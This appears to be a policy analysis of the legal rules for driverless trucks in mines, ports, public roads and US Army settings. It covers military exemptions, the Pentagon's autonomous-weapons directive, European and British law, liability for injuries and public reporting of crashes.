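When a driverless truck crosses a public road, state traffic law applies and federal motor-carrier rules may too. A serious crash there also falls under NHTSA's reporting order. Some motor-carrier rules are hard to follow with nobody aboard. If a truck stops on the highway, the driver must put out warning triangles within ten minutes, so the operator of a driverless truck needs an exemption or another lawful way to warn traffic. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department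 before they run driverless vehicles commercially on public roads.

A company can avoid most of this by building a bridge or an underpass. It can also have a driver board for the crossing, although that adds a stop to every trip. Off-road mining trucks are too wide and heavy for ordinary roads, so a mine needs the road authority's agreement even if a person is driving.

### American military vehicles and bases

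Federal vehicle safety standards exempt vehicles and equipment that a company makes for the armed forces and sells directly to them under a contract's specifications, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 571.7*, a May 2025 copy of the regulation. NHTSA told the Army in a 1975 letter that the exemption covers ordinary commercial models. In another letter, it told a contractor that nobody needed to apply for an exemption for a truck whose windscreen didn't meet the glass standard.

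The exemption applies only if the vehicle is sold to the forces, and a driverless car that the Army leases, or that a company operates on a base as a service, has not been sold to them. The contractor should assume that the civilian standards apply, which matters for trials like the one at Fort Benning.

Although military vehicles are exempt from civilian standards, the U.S. Army's *MIL-STD-1180B* set out a policy of following the intent of those standards unless that would weaken an essential military feature. NHTSA has also recommended that buyers of military school buses write the civilian rules into the contract. The Army could do the same when buying driverless trucks, for example by requiring the lights, brakes and crash protection of a civilian truck and listing each exception.

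The motor-carrier rules also exempt transport that the federal government performs itself. A contractor that hauls Army freight is not exempt just because the Army is the customer.

The Pentagon generally applies the surrounding state's traffic law on its bases. Georgia and Texas, where the Army is testing its self-driving cars, both passed laws in 2017 that allow vehicles with no human driver, so state law is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The garrison commander can close roads, set lower speed limits and bar people from the base, which is enough to create a closed route. The commander can approve the route, but declaring the truck safe for soldiers requires a safety release from the test command.

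A June 2026 presidential order probably covers driving software as well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that all AI adopted by the national security agencies be tested, and that no company be able to disable such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier of convoy software could therefore not send an update to the trucks on its own authority.

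### Why the weapons directive doesn't cover a supply truck

The Department of Defense's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), deals with mistakes in the use of force. It expressly excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they drive themselves, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore doesn't cover a driverless supply truck, even though the truck could kill someone by running them over. Carrying ammunition presumably doesn't change this, since the truck can't fire it.

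Mounting a gun on the truck does. What the Army then has to do depends on who chooses the targets, not on who drives:

| What the truck carries | Does the directive apply? | Approval by the most senior officials? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon | No | No |
| A gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely | Yes | No |
| A gun that chooses and shoots down drones by itself to protect the truck, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |
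| A gun that chooses and shoots at people by itself | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |

For the last type, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve formal development. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve again before fielding, but one of the under secretaries is different from the first round. For the types in the two middle rows, officials must still record why the weapon doesn't need that review. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and operators must have clear controls and feedback.

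The exception for shooting down drones matters to convoys because drones are now a main threat to supply vehicles. It covers objects such as drones and vehicles but not people, so a gun that protects a truck from drones under the exception couldn't also fire on its own at people ambushing the truck.

The president's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted during the summer that the update was pending and that people use terms such as "autonomous weapon" inconsistently. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by December. A programme office should check the exclusion for unarmed vehicles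 each year, and again before anyone fits a weapon.

### Convoys on civilian roads

Before sending a convoy off base within the United States, the Army normally clears the route with the states it will cross. It is less clear how much power a state would have to stop a driverless convoy. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not require a federal employee driving a mail truck to hold a state licence, but suggested that general traffic rules might still bind that driver. By that reasoning, a state probably couldn't require a permit for the Army's driving software, though it might require the trucks to obey red lights. The Army has good reason to seek states' consent anyway, since it needs state police to manage traffic and respond to crashes.

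Abroad, the host country's consent matters more. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951 requires visiting troops to respect the law of the country they are in. It also requires the host to accept a visiting soldier's driving licence, but this doesn't cover a vehicle with no driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022 an automated driving system can meet this requirement if it complies with national law, but only inside the country whose law allows it. A driverless convoy from a Dutch port to Poland would need each country on its route to allow it.

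Some countries' laws make exceptions for military traffic, but these tend to be narrow. Allied forces in Germany, for example, may depart from German traffic rules only when military needs are urgent, and must still consider public safety. A routine motorway delivery would be unlikely to qualify. The simplest lawful peacetime option is to keep a licensed driver in every cab, as the Army did in Kuwait and Australia did in Victoria.

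In a war zone, the commander's orders and the law of armed conflict largely replace peacetime traffic rules. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, even when the trucks have no drivers. An agreement with the host government may add conditions.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a company sells the same driving kit to an army and a port, the Act covers only the port's use. The Act could also cover a kit that an army lends to a civilian relief agency.

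The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed zone with protection around it, to detect people, animals and obstacles near it, or to do both. Open-pit mines and mixed-traffic ports already use these approaches. A supervisor must also be able to stop the machine from a distance. The manufacturer normally certifies its own product, but an independent body must assess some safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" machine learning. It is debatable whether that includes a neural network that stops learning before the machine leaves the factory. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military purposes.

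EU type approval, which governs the sale of vehicles for road use, is optional for vehicles designed mainly for quarries, ports and building sites, and doesn't cover vehicles made only for armed forces. An operator who later wants to use such a truck on a public road would have to get it approved first.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers roads and other public places. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A licensed operator is responsible for trips with nobody aboard who could take over. The main scheme is not yet in force in December 2026, and the government planned to start it in the second half of 2027.

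Driverless trucks inside Felixstowe's fence fall mainly under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires the port to keep employees and visitors safe. That could change on any port road the public can use. The Act also applies to the armed forces, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive can only formally censure the defence ministry, not prosecute it.

### Who answers for an injury

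People who run mines in Western Australia can be punished personally. The 2020 Act includes an offence of industrial manslaughter, with up to 20 years in prison, and according to Gilbert + Tobin, companies can no longer pay their directors' fines. Controllers and mechanics must also take reasonable care, but an operator can't transfer its own duty to them or to the truck's supplier.

For American military trucks, the answer depends mostly on who was hurt and where:

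- A civilian hurt in the United States can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but only for a negligent or wrongful act by an employee. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the Act doesn't allow strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. If the software fails, the claimant has to find a person who was careless, such as a mechanic who skipped a sensor check.
- A soldier hurt on duty generally can't sue the government at all, under a Supreme Court decision of 1950.
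- A civilian hurt in a NATO country usually claims from the host government. If American forces alone were at fault, the United States bears 75 percent of the cost and the host the rest.
- A civilian hurt elsewhere abroad may receive a payment under the Foreign Claims Act, but not for harm that results from combat.

Manufacturers can also often escape liability for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the manufacturer warned of dangers it knew about. It is unclear how well this defence fits driving software, because the Army may specify what a truck must do and leave the company to decide how. The Army should settle in the contract who keeps the driving data after a crash, since claimants will find it hard to prove their case without them.

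### The settings compared

| Setting | Who approves | Who inspects | What operators must report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, Western Australia | The operator | State inspectors | Deaths, serious injuries, listed dangerous incidents | Summaries of some incidents |
| Surface mine, US | The operator | MSHA, at least twice a year | Accidents and injuries | Injury data and alerts after deaths |
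| Gated industrial road, US | The road's owner and the trucking company | OSHA, usually after a complaint or accident | Workers' deaths and serious injuries | Very little |
| Public road, Texas | State motor vehicle department | State police and federal agencies | Serious crashes, to NHTSA | Individual crash reports |
| US Army base | Army safety officials for the truck, the commander for the route | Mostly the Army | Accidents, inside the Army | What the Army releases |
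| US convoy abroad | The commander, within limits set by Army safety officials and the host country | The Army, and the host where an agreement allows | Accidents, inside the Army | What the Army or host releases |

OSHA has only a small role in the two Army rows. A 1980 executive order excludes military personnel and uniquely military equipment from the safety programme for federal workplaces. The programme would probably still cover civilian staff who load a commercial driverless truck at an Army depot.

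### Did lighter rules bring driverless vehicles sooner?

Light rules made it easier for mines to start using driverless trucks. Rio Tinto's arrived in Western Australia in 2008, seven years before the state had a code of practice for them. No agency had to certify the software as a driver, and the company could change a road and its traffic rules together.

Light rules alone have not been enough, though. The US Army and trucking companies were still working on their vehicles long after the law allowed them. Army trucks have been exempt from federal vehicle standards for at least half a century, yet by December 2026 the Army still had no driverless supply trucks in regular service. Texas passed its first driverless vehicle law in 2017, but Aurora didn't begin hauling freight with an empty cab there until 2025. Kodiak's trucks on private oilfield roads needed even less permission, but they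 started only a few months before Aurora's.

American mines also fit the claim poorly. They needed no special approval either, but few had driverless trucks by 2020, while Australia had hundreds of them. Australia's high wages, remote sites and very large iron ore mines explain that gap better than the law does. China's official targets for driverless equipment are encouragement rather than light regulation.

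Strict rules can delay driverless vehicles. California barred driverless heavy trucks from its public roads for years, and Kodiak, a Californian company, did its driverless work in Texas. But lifting a ban helps only if the vehicles are ready. Mines started early because they control their roads, which also let lawmakers leave them alone, since hardly any outsiders were at risk.

### The worry about scrutiny

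Critics of exemptions worry more that the public won't learn about crashes than that the vehicles lack a permit. NHTSA publishes reports of serious robotaxi crashes, but if an army truck hits a contractor on a base, the collision may appear only in an internal report. The Army does investigate serious accidents, but it also buys and uses the trucks, and a critical finding could delay a programme its leaders want.

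The public may learn little even about weapons reviews, where formal oversight is strongest. In October 2023, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers. Unarmed trucks get no such review, so there is no review decision to disclose.

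Congress may change this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill deals with autonomous weapons and military AI, so whether it would cover supply trucks depends on the final wording. The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two thirds. If both happened, the Pentagon would collect more reports but have fewer independent testers to follow them up.

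Keeping some of this information secret is reasonable, because an enemy could use a list of the situations in which convoy trucks stop. But that argument is weak for accidents on bases at home. The Army could publish the kilometres driven with nobody aboard, the number of collisions and the number of people hurt without saying where or why the software failed. A regulator that lets a mine approve its own driverless trucks could require the mine to publish its truck hours in return.
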